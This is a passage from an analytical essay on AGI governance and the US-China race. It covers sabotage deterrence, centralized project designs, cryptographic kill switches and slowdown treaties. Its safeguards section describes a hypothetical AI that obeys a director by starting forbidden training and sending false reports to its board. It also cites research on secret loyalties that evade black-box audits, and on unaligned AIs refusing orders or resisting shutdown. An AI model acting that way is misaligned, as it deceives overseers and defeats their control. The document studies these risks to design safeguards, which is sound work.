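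Better security doesn't get the United States out of this trap. If China can spy on the project, it can copy the work and keep up. If it can't, it has more reason to attack. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to race without a serious risk of war:

- China might not realize what superintelligence would mean. But then it wouldn't be racing, and the United States wouldn't need to either.
- The United States might hide its progress, but a project this large would be very hard to hide.
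- China might expect to win. This would require such a close race that the United States had no lead to spend on safety.

Racing might still be inevitable if this were a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman think it is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does too. Two of the numbers in their table of payoffs seem to be swapped. With those corrected, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If *p* is the chance that the other country holds back, holding back is worth 10*p* on average and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so holding back is better when *p* is more than 1/9, or about 11%.

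This low threshold depends on the payoffs, which are only illustrative. If racing alone were worth 9 instead of 2, each country would have to be more than 50% sure that the other was holding back. If it were worth more than 10, the countries would be in a prisoner's dilemma after all. A government confident that it could control its AI would highly value winning alone, so Katzke and Futerman's argument is most likely to persuade leaders who already share their fears.

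Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt that China is racing to superintelligence yet, at least judging by its public behavior. They don't see the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and the United States has repeatedly loosened restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. But they warn that China may feel forced to race if Americans keep talking as though it were already racing.

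Rendall and his co-authors also question Aschenbrenner's idea of using the lead to work on safety. It works only if China doesn't attack first, if the United States can then get Beijing to accept its safety rules without intolerable losses, and if the US government wants to use its lead this way. They think the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be aligned.

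### Would rivals sabotage the project?

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) predict that rivals would sabotage any country's bid for dominance through AI. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang was then running the data company Scale AI. They call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction that deters nuclear war. A rival would begin with covert sabotage and could escalate to open cyberattacks, strikes on data centers and finally attacks on targets unrelated to AI.

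The three authors therefore oppose a Manhattan Project for superintelligence. They want governments to tell one another which projects would provoke an attack, and to avoid fortifying their data centers in ways that look threatening. A merger would probably make sabotage more tempting, because one national project looks more like a bid for dominance than several companies selling chatbots do. If the project gathered its chips at one secure site, a single attack could also do more damage.

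Critics doubt that governments would know when to attack. Hendrycks has suggested that they act if a rival sets thousands of AIs to fully automated AI research. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis objects that companies approach this point gradually, with each new model doing a little more of the work. A government that waited until it was sure a company had reached this point might have very little time left to respond. Foreign spies would also have to judge abilities that even developers find hard to predict.

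Abecassis also expects sabotage to delay a project without stopping it. If attackers corrupt a training run, the developers can go back to an earlier saved version. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear program, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In tabletop exercises that Abecassis has seen, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects, which then continued more slowly. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that sabotage would hardly stop chips and algorithms from improving. If both sides protected their projects well against hackers and other saboteurs, only the threat of missile attacks would remain.

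A government might also be too frightened to carry out its threat. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, point out that in 2018 the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that a threat can work without a precise trigger. Nobody knows exactly how large a cyberattack on the American power grid would have to be to bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tried to find out. They expect fully automated research to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to disrupt it. They also think MAIM would be useful even if a determined country kept going, because the country would have to divert resources from research to protecting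 its data centers.

Oscar Delaney later put rough numbers on the argument in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*. He gives a 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence. If China does expect this, he gives a 60% chance that its attacks will delay American AI by at least six months and, if they do, a 60% chance that the United States will back down. Multiplying these gives about 25%, which he treats as the chance that the standoff will slow AI by six months or more. But his second step already includes a six-month delay, so by his numbers the chance of such a delay is about 42%, whether or not the United States then backs down.

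These are one person's guesses, but sabotage could ruin the case for a merger even if it only delays the project. If pooling chips gains four months and the sabotage it provokes delays the project by six, the United States ends up two months behind where it would have been if it had kept its companies separate.

### Fewer targets, richer prize

AI companies are poorly protected. Hendrycks and Khoja call security at most of them "remarkably lax", and Wildeford and Delaney think China could very likely steal a model if it wanted to. A merger would leave fewer security systems that could fail and perhaps fewer models to guard. The merged project would also have more money for security than any one company, and access to the government's best protection.

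But thieves would also have more to gain from a merged project, so Forethought expects it to attract more serious attacks, and perhaps earlier ones, before its defenses are ready. A merger also reduces only some kinds of exposure. Four companies that merge need only one network login system, but they may still have as many employees to bribe and buildings to break into. If the project grew much larger than the four companies combined, it could be harder to protect than they were.

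The constant surveillance and isolation that come with secrecy might put off some of the best researchers. Katzke and Futerman note that even the Manhattan Project leaked important information to the Soviet Union.

The government could also improve security without a merger, by protecting several companies itself or making strong security a condition of doing business. Forethought thinks companies might be willing to meet very high standards, because they stand to make so much money from AI. Better technology could make strong security cheaper for all of them.

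Merging AI projects into one would probably do more to stop weaker thieves from stealing models than to stop China. A criminal gang may give up when the defenses improve, but China has the money and skill to keep trying, and a merger aimed at beating it would give it a stronger reason to. So the merger could help keep dangerous models away from terrorists and small states without doing much to preserve the American lead.

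Theft of a model doesn't always erase the United States' whole lead. Delaney observes that China might still fall behind with the same models because it has fewer chips to run them on, so the United States could run many more copies to do research.

Stronger security also conflicts with MAIM. Delaney suggests that people who want that standoff to last should not aim for the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals can see what a project is doing and disrupt it with hackers rather than missiles. Aschenbrenner, by contrast, wants the Project to be as secure as possible. A government would have to choose how much of the project to let its rivals see, and showing them more would probably let them steal more.

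### Who has a usable lead in late 2026?

No American company seems to have much of a lead over its domestic competitors. Epoch AI's newsletter of November 11, 2026 reported that Anthropic's newly released Claude Fable 5.2 had scored a record 174 on Epoch's capability index, five points more than OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. According to Epoch AI, the best score has been rising by about 14 points a year, so five points is roughly four months of progress. Within about a week, Epoch AI found that OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied the record, so OpenAI would have caught up almost immediately if Anthropic had paused to use its lead.

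The American lead over China is larger. Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing center, estimated in April that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind.

Then in July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the model had beaten Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, in a public ranking of chatbots, and cost 40% less. But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it did significantly worse than the newest leading models at cyber tasks. The cyber result matters more for the race, because a government looking for a military advantage cares more about hacking than about how well a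 model chats.

Other sources disagree even about whether the gap between the best American and Chinese models is shrinking. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes it as almost completely closed, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from a state-run newspaper, put it at a record low of around 3% in October. Ahmed (2026) warned on November 27, in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind, citing export controls and a crackdown on distillation, in which developers train a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

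Part of the disagreement is about units, since a gap that is small as a percentage can amount to months. At a score of 170 on Epoch AI's index, 3% is about five points, which is again roughly four months. The estimate also depends on the method, as scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*. Suppose a new Chinese model scores 160, and American models scored 158 nine months ago and 163 five months ago. The gap is nine months if measured from the weaker American model and five if measured from the stronger one. Scaling01 prefers to fit a smooth line through each country's results and compare the lines.

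These comparisons all use released models, so a company that keeps its best system to itself may be further ahead than they suggest. Judging by them, the United States probably leads China by about four to nine months. That would be long enough for the three-month delay in Aschenbrenner's scenario, but far too short for years of alignment research. The United States could use its lead to delay only if all the leading American companies stopped together and nobody stole their models. Either a merger or regulation could get the companies to stop together.

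A merger of American AI companies could also leave the United States worse off in the race if China responded by pooling its own companies' resources. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three leading American companies with dozens of strong Chinese ones. If those dozens now divide a limited supply of chips, pooling the chips might speed up China more than merging three companies would speed up the United States.

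### The talks of September and November

The two governments have at least started to discuss the danger. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China about AI and a channel for handling AI incidents, as Axios reported that month in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, and in the Chinese account, AI should stay "always under human control".

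US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reported that no written statement released after the talks contained this agreement.

Neither government is known to have promised to slow down, limit the training of new models or let the other inspect its data centers. The talks therefore haven't given either side a reason to use any lead it has to work on safety, as a verified agreement might. The incident channel could still be useful if an American training run failed mysteriously, because officials could ask Beijing about it before deciding that they were under attack. They would have to believe the answer, though, which would be harder if the United States had just merged its AI companies to beat China.

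## Can a central project be designed so that nobody can abuse it?

The founders of a single AGI project could give it an independent board, require it to sell access to outsiders and ban it from lobbying politicians. Davidson and Hadshar of Forethought think such limits might help, but point out that they would be "a matter of policy, not competitive survival". A company that cheats its customers loses them to rivals, whatever its managers intend, but a project without rivals would follow its rules only while its leaders wanted to or somebody could force them to. If those leaders controlled a superintelligence, perhaps nobody could force them.

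Suppose a project's board votes to delay training a more powerful AI until some safety tests are finished. The director tells the project's existing AI to start the training anyway and to send the board false reports that the chips are idle. An obedient AI would do both. To stop the director, somebody would have to find out in time and still have enough power to act.

### A project that only trains and tests

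Davidson and Hadshar suggest limiting a central project to safety tests and pre-training, the stage in which an AI model learns general abilities from an enormous amount of data. The project would have to share models nearly as good as its best with several private companies. These companies would adapt the models for particular uses, for example as legal assistants or programming agents, and compete to sell them.

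The project couldn't charge the public monopoly prices or spend AI profits on political campaigns. American companies would also stop racing one another to train bigger models, because only the project could train them. Experts at several companies would study each model the project released, and they might notice if the model secretly favored someone.

But the project would need some very powerful finished systems. To test whether a model can automate AI research, for example, the testers have to turn it into an AI researcher. The project would then have a system that could speed up its work, along with more chips than anyone else in the country. The companies would compete only with one another, because they couldn't train a replacement if the project stopped supplying them.

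Somebody would therefore have to keep the project to its limited job. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes a board of technical experts for a project run by the US government. Congress would give the board legal authority to approve or reject major steps, such as training a new model or giving an AI system more permissions. Technical staff would report to the board regularly, and whenever they increased effective computing power by a set amount or a model showed a dangerous ability from a predefined list.

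For emergencies, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying CRITIC, a system that sends urgent intelligence to the President and other top officials. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time such messages took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Staff who thought the project was being reckless could stay anonymous by having a representative argue their case. The project would also prepare for an attempted power grab by its own people.

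These measures would probably restrain a director who was merely in a hurry, but they would be less effective against one who had the President's support, or who had replaced most of the staff with AI, leaving few people to object.

### Why the first project might end up governing the world

Forethought explains how a project could become a world government in practice without anyone planning it. Developers have to choose the principles their AI will follow, often in a document called a constitution or model specification, and somebody has to settle unclear cases and approve changes. The obvious choice is the project's own governing board, which would be unremarkable for an ordinary chatbot. But if the AI quickly improved itself into a superintelligence, the board would have the final say over something strong enough to overpower every government. The board might give that power away, for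 example by publishing the model, but it wouldn't have to.

The board would gain this power only if the project won a decisive strategic advantage. A private company is the least likely to win one, because its government can step in first, but a national project has no higher authority at home to stop it. Foreign governments might still restrain it. If they joined the project, they could vote on its actions, but fewer powerful countries would remain outside to oppose it.

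Forethought leans toward having a coalition of democracies run the project under a temporary agreement. Company boards aren't designed for political power, and a chief executive with AGI might ignore the board and shareholders. Each country's share of the votes should be fixed, since a country could otherwise gain votes by creating millions of digital citizens.

Forethought doesn't want every country to have an equal say, partly because it fears this would make authoritarian rule more likely. It also argues that most of the benefit comes from moving from one ruler to a government that represents hundreds of millions of people. Including all eight billion would increase the number represented by only a further factor of about ten. But the billions left out would live under a government in which they had no vote, and some of their own governments have nuclear weapons.

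### Intelsat for AGI

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes a real project that the United States dominated but did not completely control. Intelsat was the consortium that built the first global communications satellite network. The United States had the technology to build the network alone, but it wanted to win over other countries during the Cold War. In 1964 it founded Intelsat with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia, only two years after Congress passed the law that started the process.

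The United States began with 60.1% of the votes. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed another 12.5%, which it couldn't get without some European support. The satellites covered every continent by 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing. In 1973, a permanent agreement replaced the temporary one and capped the American share at 40%.

William MacAskill's *My favourite version of an international AGI project* (2026) adapts this arrangement to AGI. It is the central proposal in Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), a set of mostly unfinished research notes. Their main idea is to give other countries real influence over a few crucial decisions and let the United States run everything else, so that bureaucracy doesn't stall the project.

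The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The first five already share intelligence, and the other four supply essential parts of the chip industry. The project would hire one or more companies to develop AGI. Member countries would need its permission to train any other model with more than 10^27 arithmetic operations.

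China and Taiwan could join later. MacAskill leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make Chinese membership more likely. Countries that stayed outside but followed the training limit and didn't attack members would get a share of the profits, access to some models, and a promise that members wouldn't use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that broke these conditions would lose all trade in AI.

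The United States would own 52% of the project, and the other eight founders would together own 15%. Another 10% would be reserved for countries in good standing, and the remaining 23% would be for sale. Votes would follow ownership, so the United States could settle ordinary questions alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes. These would include limits on the AI's constitution, when to deploy a model, changes to the treaty, and enforcement.

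In Forethought's summary of the plan, two-thirds of the founders must also agree to major decisions, which means at least six of the nine. The draft treaty at the end of the same note leaves this condition out. Companies may buy shares but don't get votes. If they bought the whole 23% and only voting shares counted, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 points, or 67.5%. Without the founders' condition, that would be enough to rewrite the treaty by itself.

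Restoring the condition would fix that problem, but the other members still could never outvote the United States to punish it for breaking the rules, because enforcement is a major decision. MacAskill gives the United States this much power because he doesn't expect it to join otherwise.

MacAskill thinks his plan would still be safer than a purely American project, because the allies would demand checks and balances and could oppose a slide into dictatorship. It would also look more legitimate, and pooling resources might give it a longer lead. But involving more governments would mean more bureaucracy and more places for spies to get in. Compared with well-regulated private companies, the plan would reduce racing but concentrate power. A United Nations project would be more legitimate than his, but he considers it less feasible and more likely to get stuck in the Security Council.

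The United States might join to share the cost, attract foreign researchers and secure its supply of chips. Its allies could also pressure it. The Netherlands, for example, could threaten to withhold the machines that make the most advanced chips. MacAskill admits that such threats sound implausible today, but he expects governments to behave very differently if they think they are about to lose all their power.

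He tentatively calls an international project the best feasible option. In a footnote to another copy of the note, Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, he says he has become more hesitant since writing it. He now thinks it more likely that AI research will speed up only moderately, and that companies will solve alignment because doing so is profitable.

### Selling shares in AGI

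In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom prefers building on company law to inventing a new organization. In his model, one or more corporations develop AGI, and people and governments worldwide can buy shares. Bostrom suggests that a single foreign country might own up to 20%. The US government would regulate the corporations but promise not to nationalize them or impose punitive taxes.

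If there were several corporations, the arrangement would be close to the present one. If there were only one, which Bostrom calls AGI Corp, the government might help it by letting it buy its competitors or by restricting their access to chips. He doesn't say which version is better.

Bostrom hopes that powerful people who own part of AGI will defend the corporation's independence, and that rival countries with a share of the profits will be less eager to race against the corporation or sabotage it. He also argues that his model is fairer than an American national project, which would exclude 95.8% of the world's population. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone owns the same amount and close to 1 if one person owns everything. The coefficient is roughly 0.90 to 0.92 for worldwide share ownership, and would be 0.96 for a project that all Americans owned equally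 and nobody else owned.

This comparison is more informative about profits than about control. In Bostrom's example, a share carries 1, 10 or 1,000 votes, depending on its class. If 1% of the shares had 1,000 votes each and the rest had one, that 1% would carry 91% of the votes. Bostrom would like votes to be widely spread, but he also suggests the 1,000-vote shares might go to founders and other key parties.

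In the discussion under Bostrom's paper, Wei Dai gives a real example of ownership without control. He writes that he turned down an early chance to invest in Anthropic, and recalls that a fund manager would have held the investors' votes. His main objection to Bostrom's model is that it would reward founders and early investors for work he thinks has made a catastrophe more likely. Bostrom replies that society should hesitate to confiscate what people earned under the existing rules, although it could raise taxes on extremely large gains.

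Bostrom also compares his model with two better-known ones. A project like the Manhattan Project would need huge amounts of public money, give the security services control of AGI, and be less transparent than a public company. A project like CERN would be fairer to other countries, but it would take a long time to set up, and its international staff would make it very hard to keep secrets. It also wouldn't stop anyone else from building AGI unless governments agreed to end their own projects. Bostrom thinks that if governments became willing to do that, they might also accept AGI Corp.

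*Open Global Investment comparisons and critique* rates how much each model concentrates power, relying partly on its compilers' judgment. It rates AGI Corp "low", the Intelsat model "medium", and the Manhattan and CERN models "high". The rating for AGI Corp is hard to accept, because although its shares may be widely held, its managers could control the only advanced AI in the country if the government has helped it eliminate its competitors.

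### The director ignores the vote

The table compares three central projects with Bostrom's version with several companies. The entry on the national project assumes it also has the board Hastings-Woodhouse proposes.

| Design | Owner | Who can give the AI orders | Who gets access | What others can do if the leaders break the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National project limited to training and tests | Probably the US government | The project's leaders, within limits set by the board | Several companies and their customers | The board can forbid a step, and staff can report it |
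| Intelsat for AGI | Member countries and investors | The companies it hires, under the members' rules | Members, and to a lesser extent countries in good standing | Members can vote to act unless the US blocks them, or switch off data centers |
| AGI Corp | Shareholders worldwide | Its managers | Customers, unless the US restricts sales | The board can dismiss managers, and the US can halt development |
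| Several AGI companies | Each company's shareholders | Each company's managers | Customers of each company | The same remedies, and customers can go to competitors |

In the national project, the director's order to start the training would be illegal. The board could go to court as soon as it found out, and auditors or staff might discover the false reports. But if the President sided with the director, the board would need officials to enforce a court's decision against their own commander. The private companies might notice that the project had stopped sharing new models, but by then it could be too far ahead for them to do much.

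The Intelsat design works much better against a director acting alone than against one the US government supports. If the director acted alone, the United States and its allies would all want to stop the training, and together they would have the votes and the data centers to do it. If the US government supported the director, it could block any vote to enforce the rules. The allies could switch off the chips on their own territory, but half of the project's computing power would be in the United States, and stopping that half would require switches that the Americans couldn't disable. The allies could also stop sending new chipmaking equipment, but the chips already in American data centers would keep running.

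The board of AGI Corp could dismiss the director, and if the director refused to leave, the US government could shut down the training. Bostrom counts this as an advantage of his model, because neither the company nor the government has all the power. This check fails if the two conspire. Foreign shareholders could sue, but an American court would have to hear the case and the American government would have to respect its ruling. Countries that hosted some of the company's data centers could seize them.

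How well a CERN-style project resisted abuse would depend on how its members divided the votes and the chips. If one country hosted nearly all the chips, the others could withdraw their money and staff but might be unable to stop the training.

With several companies, the director of one could ignore its board just as easily. But the others would still have AI of similar ability, so even a malicious director couldn't use a monopoly to dominate everyone. Competition wouldn't stop the dangerous training, though, and might push the other companies to start their own.

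Nor is competition guaranteed to last. Keeping the companies roughly equal may take the same kind of enforceable rules that a central project would.

A competitor abroad could also limit a central American project. *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) proposes that countries other than the United States and China pool their data, experts and pre-training. It counts 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers as coming from or working in these countries. If the project succeeded, it could expose American misconduct and sell the world an alternative, and the US government couldn't simply shut it down by a vote. But it would need much more investment to keep up with the leaders, and it would add another AGI project that might go wrong.

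### Has the United States kept such promises?

Bostrom's best historical example is the Quebec Agreement, the wartime deal on nuclear weapons that Aschenbrenner uses as his model for an alliance. In 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill also agreed that full cooperation should continue after the war unless both sides agreed to end it. But in 1946, after the bomb had worked, Congress passed the McMahon Act, which cut Britain off from the technology, and Britain had to build its own bomb at great expense.

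A treaty ratified by the Senate would be somewhat safer than the wartime agreements, but Congress can override a treaty with a later law. Bostrom therefore puts more trust in property rights. The US Constitution requires the government to pay fair compensation when it takes private property, and foreign shareholders can claim this protection too.

This protects investors' money better than their influence. The government could take over AGI Corp, pay every shareholder a fair price and then do what it liked with the AI. That might satisfy a pension fund, but it would not satisfy another government that had bought shares to have a say over superintelligence.

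The real Intelsat is a more encouraging precedent, because the United States did let its share of the votes fall as promised. It had expected its technological lead to shrink anyway, and mostly wanted to control early choices about what kind of satellites to build. With AGI, its lead might grow during the temporary agreement. MacAskill's draft would replace that agreement no later than five years after AGI or 2045, whichever came first. If AI advanced very quickly, the United States could be much stronger by then and have little reason to accept a smaller share.

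### Locks, audits and refusals

Some safeguards could make it harder for the leaders to break their promises. Bostrom describes a switch for which several countries each hold a secret digital key and use it to send regular signed messages to the data centers. The machines run only while enough messages arrive. With nine countries and a minimum of four messages, any six could stop the project by staying silent, but five could not. The director couldn't get around this by cutting the connection, because that would stop the machines too.

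MacAskill also wants to encrypt the trained model and split control of it among the nine founders, so that at least six have to agree to unlock it. One method he mentions is Shamir's secret sharing. The key would be one point on a randomly chosen curve, and each founder would get a different point. Any six founders could combine their points to work out the curve and find the key. Five points would be compatible with every possible key, so five founders who conspired would learn nothing about it.

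Both methods are better than a promise, since the director can't continue without other people's cooperation. But they weaken once the project is running. Somebody has to unlock the model to use it, and whoever controls the building might then copy it. The host country could also remove the switches from the chips, perhaps with advice from the AI. MacAskill doubts that the United States would even accept such switches. He suggests instead that each founder own some of the chips and be able to destroy them. This would slow a country that broke the agreement, but it would leave that country's own chips intact.

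Auditors could check an AI for secret loyalties before the project put it to work. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) shows that auditors who can only question a model may miss a loyalty that appears in very specific circumstances. An audit can also raise false alarms, because ordinary models gave some answers that looked loyal when testers used extreme prompts. Auditors who could examine the training data and the inside of the model would have a better chance. But even a perfect audit wouldn't have prevented the false reports to the board, because the AI in that case had no secret loyalty and was obeying its director, as its builders intended.

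The AI would have to refuse the order. MacAskill's draft says the AI's constitution should prevent the AI from being loyal to any one person or country. An AI that followed such a constitution would decline to start the training and would tell the board about the order. This would protect the board in the way that honest officials and soldiers protect a parliament when they refuse a president's illegal order. This is the most promising safeguard because it would still work after AI had replaced the human staff.

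For this to work, the AI needs a reliable record of what the board decided. The director might show it forged minutes, so board members would need to sign their votes in a way the AI could verify. The director might also try to retrain the AI to be more obedient. Shared keys would help prevent this if nobody could change the model without unlocking it again. The safeguards therefore work better together, but they all have to be in place before the director has an AI that can defeat them.

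An AI that can refuse its director's bad orders might also refuse good ones, because it has misunderstood the rules or because it is unaligned and wants an excuse. Its builders could reduce this risk by letting it refuse tasks but never resist being switched off. The director in the example could then shut down the AI that refused, but would still need another AI, or people willing to break the law, to do the training.

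## The case for a negotiated slowdown, and the power needed to enforce it

Most of those safeguards don't exist yet, and a developer in a race has little reason to wait for them. A negotiated slowdown would give people time to build them and to work on alignment. But somebody would have to find and stop any developer in the world who refused to slow down.

### MIRI's change of plan

In 2017 MIRI thought the most likely good outcome began with a careful team building a limited AGI. In 2023 it turned to persuading governments and the public to halt the race, because it had concluded that alignment research was very unlikely to advance fast enough to prevent human extinction. Yudkowsky had granted that a hundred years with unlimited retries would be enough to solve alignment. But he said that society as it stands wouldn't solve it even with 30 to 50 years of hard work, because its institutions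 can't tell real progress from bogus progress. He thought people would have to make themselves more intelligent first.

Fear of concentrated power had little to do with the change. A MIRI staff member said in an online discussion that if AI could easily be used for jobs such as building nanotechnology, the priority would be to use it to stop anyone else from destroying the world. But the staff member thought people were very unlikely to be able to control the first superintelligence, and that warning governments about misuse would therefore mainly encourage them to race so that the right side got it first.

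Wei Dai replied that MIRI had once been overconfident about solving alignment and was probably overconfident again, this time about how hard it is. If alignment seemed to go well for a few years, everyone calling for a pause might lose credibility along with MIRI. Dai put the chance of disaster from failed alignment at about 50%, and the chance of disaster if alignment succeeds at about 50%, for a total of about 75%. These estimates count the loss of most of the future's value as a disaster. Anyone who accepts the second estimate has a reason to slow down even if alignment turns out to be easy.

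### A halt by treaty

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues describe the halt that MIRI's researchers want. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, it would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. If China paused too, the next country would probably catch up in a couple of years. They therefore want the United States and China to lead a worldwide halt, which might last for decades.

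The treaty would sort training runs by the number of arithmetic operations they use:

- Nobody could train a model with more than 10^24 operations. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times that.
- Developers would need permission for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and inspectors would monitor them.
- Smaller runs would need no permission.

Anyone with more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each performs about 10^15 useful operations a second, 16 would take about a week to reach the lower limit and two years to reach the upper one. Governments would look for hidden chips using sales records, electricity consumption, informants and spies.

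Scher and his co-authors also want to ban research that would make general AI more capable, though they admit that banning research is normally a bad idea. Better algorithms have been cutting the computation needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 operations to train today would take 10^22 in just over four years, and developers could then train it without anyone watching. The authors think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research, so governments could check on them through interviews and whistleblowers.

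An Executive Council, made up at first of only the United States and China, would run the treaty. Countries that stayed out would lose access to AI chips and chipmaking equipment. If one of them tried to build superintelligence anyway, the coalition would begin with diplomacy and sanctions and could then disrupt the work in other ways, which Scher and colleagues don't specify. Yudkowsky wrote more bluntly in a March 2023 essay for *Time* that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike.

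The authors concede that a government could abuse the power to track chips and researchers, but they argue that the present course is far more dangerous because an aligned superintelligence might leave one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology ever built. This is a good argument for anyone who expects the first superintelligence to obey its owners, but it is weaker coming from MIRI, where people think this is very unlikely.

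### Plan A

Other advocates of a slowdown want AI to keep improving, but much more slowly. In July 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2040*, a scenario about how this might work, subtitled "Plan A". It is a recommendation, unlike the group's earlier forecast, *AI 2027*. In the new scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Thomas Larsen, who led the project, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that he wants the change to take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

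The two governments first declare where their AI chips are, and the world temporarily stops training new models. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a contributor to the scenario, says the governments locate about 98.5% of existing chips and move them to data centers that both sides can inspect. Companies then resume training under a limit on how capable their AI may be, which both governments raise together.

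In the mid-2030s they stop at AI about as good as the best human experts. Vast numbers of these AIs work on alignment inside guarded data centers, while AIs from other companies and countries watch them. If they don't succeed, the pause can continue. In this scenario, they do succeed, and around 2040 governments give aligned AIs the final say over matters such as nuclear weapons. Elected leaders and the Chinese government still make ordinary policy, but an AI would refuse to help anyone launch missiles for no reason or carry out a coup. Superintelligence follows soon after.

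*Plan A* advises against waiting much longer than this because agreements between rivals tend to break down. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, was suspended in 2023 and expired in 2026. A country might also have hidden some of the missing 1.5% of chips. *Plan A* calculates that a secret project using them would need more than a decade to become decisive, although *Additional research for Plan A* acknowledges that members of the team had different intuitions about this.

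In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if governments follow the plan, and compares this to playing Russian roulette with everyone's lives. Kokotajlo and his coauthors give estimates from 5% to 20% for the chance that governments will adopt something like it.

### Publish the research or restrict it?

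Under Plan A, companies would have to publish nearly everything about how they train AI. Outsiders could see any code or result that a company's own researchers can see, and could run the same experiments. Only customers' data, the trained models and a small amount of other sensitive information would stay private.

Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice*, by a staff member of the AI testing organization METR, describes the access outsiders have to AI companies now. METR prepared a questionnaire for the companies whose questions all had to be clearly related to the risk of misalignment. The companies' lawyers and publicity staff reviewed the answers, and the companies could remove details before METR published anything. A friend of the author compared this to checking a building's security without blueprints, by asking the staff whether they knew of any unlocked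 doors. Total transparency would make it much harder to hide a secret loyalty in an AI that an army might buy, but companies would lose extremely valuable secrets, and the United States would lose much of its lead over China.

MIRI's researchers want nearly the opposite for research that makes AI more capable. One reader made a similar case in the LessWrong discussion under the AI Futures Project announcement, warning that published research could lead to an algorithm efficient enough to run a superintelligence on modest hardware. The reader wanted penalties for passing on such discoveries, with American and Chinese officials stationed in each other's laboratories. One of the scenario's authors was open to stricter rules but thought they would make it harder for the public to judge the risks.

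Another commenter pointed out that if officials from both countries learned of an extremely efficient algorithm, either government could run it in secret. Restricting research would then keep superintelligence from small groups but not from the two most powerful states. Publishing research avoids this monopoly, but would be disastrous once such an algorithm had been discovered. The choice between restricting and publishing depends on whether such algorithms exist, which nobody knows.

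### How Plan A compares with a pivotal act

Kokotajlo says people assume that AI safety researchers want to concentrate power for the greater good. He grants that various past proposals "were basically like that", and says his group tried hard to do better. A team carrying out a pivotal act would need AI far more capable than anyone else's, and would use it to stop the others. Under Plan A, several companies in several countries would have AI of similar ability, and no single project could race ahead of the others through an intelligence explosion.

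Other measures in the scenario are meant to protect ordinary people. By 2036–37 only 8% of Americans have jobs, so the government pays everyone a dividend from AI's profits. Voters get honest AI advisers, and governments can ban AI that is extraordinarily good at persuasion. The dividend would keep people comfortable but would not replace the bargaining power they had as workers, since people living on a government payment can't strike.

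When the interviewer asked whether full transparency would be enough to stop a president who wanted to become a dictator, Kokotajlo said, "I don't think it's enough." He added that the dividend, the AI advisers and the bans on persuasion would also help. He claims only that the plan would concentrate power less than the others his group examined, except possibly a complete shutdown.

The plan also ends with something close to the sovereign AI that MIRI once hoped to build. After 2040, AIs would control the most dangerous weapons, and people might be unable to take that control back. People would have had a decade to study the decision, and many governments and companies would have watched the preparations. That is far better than one team deciding in secret, but most governments still wouldn't have a full vote. *Introducing Plan A* calls them "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers".

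### Destroying the computers

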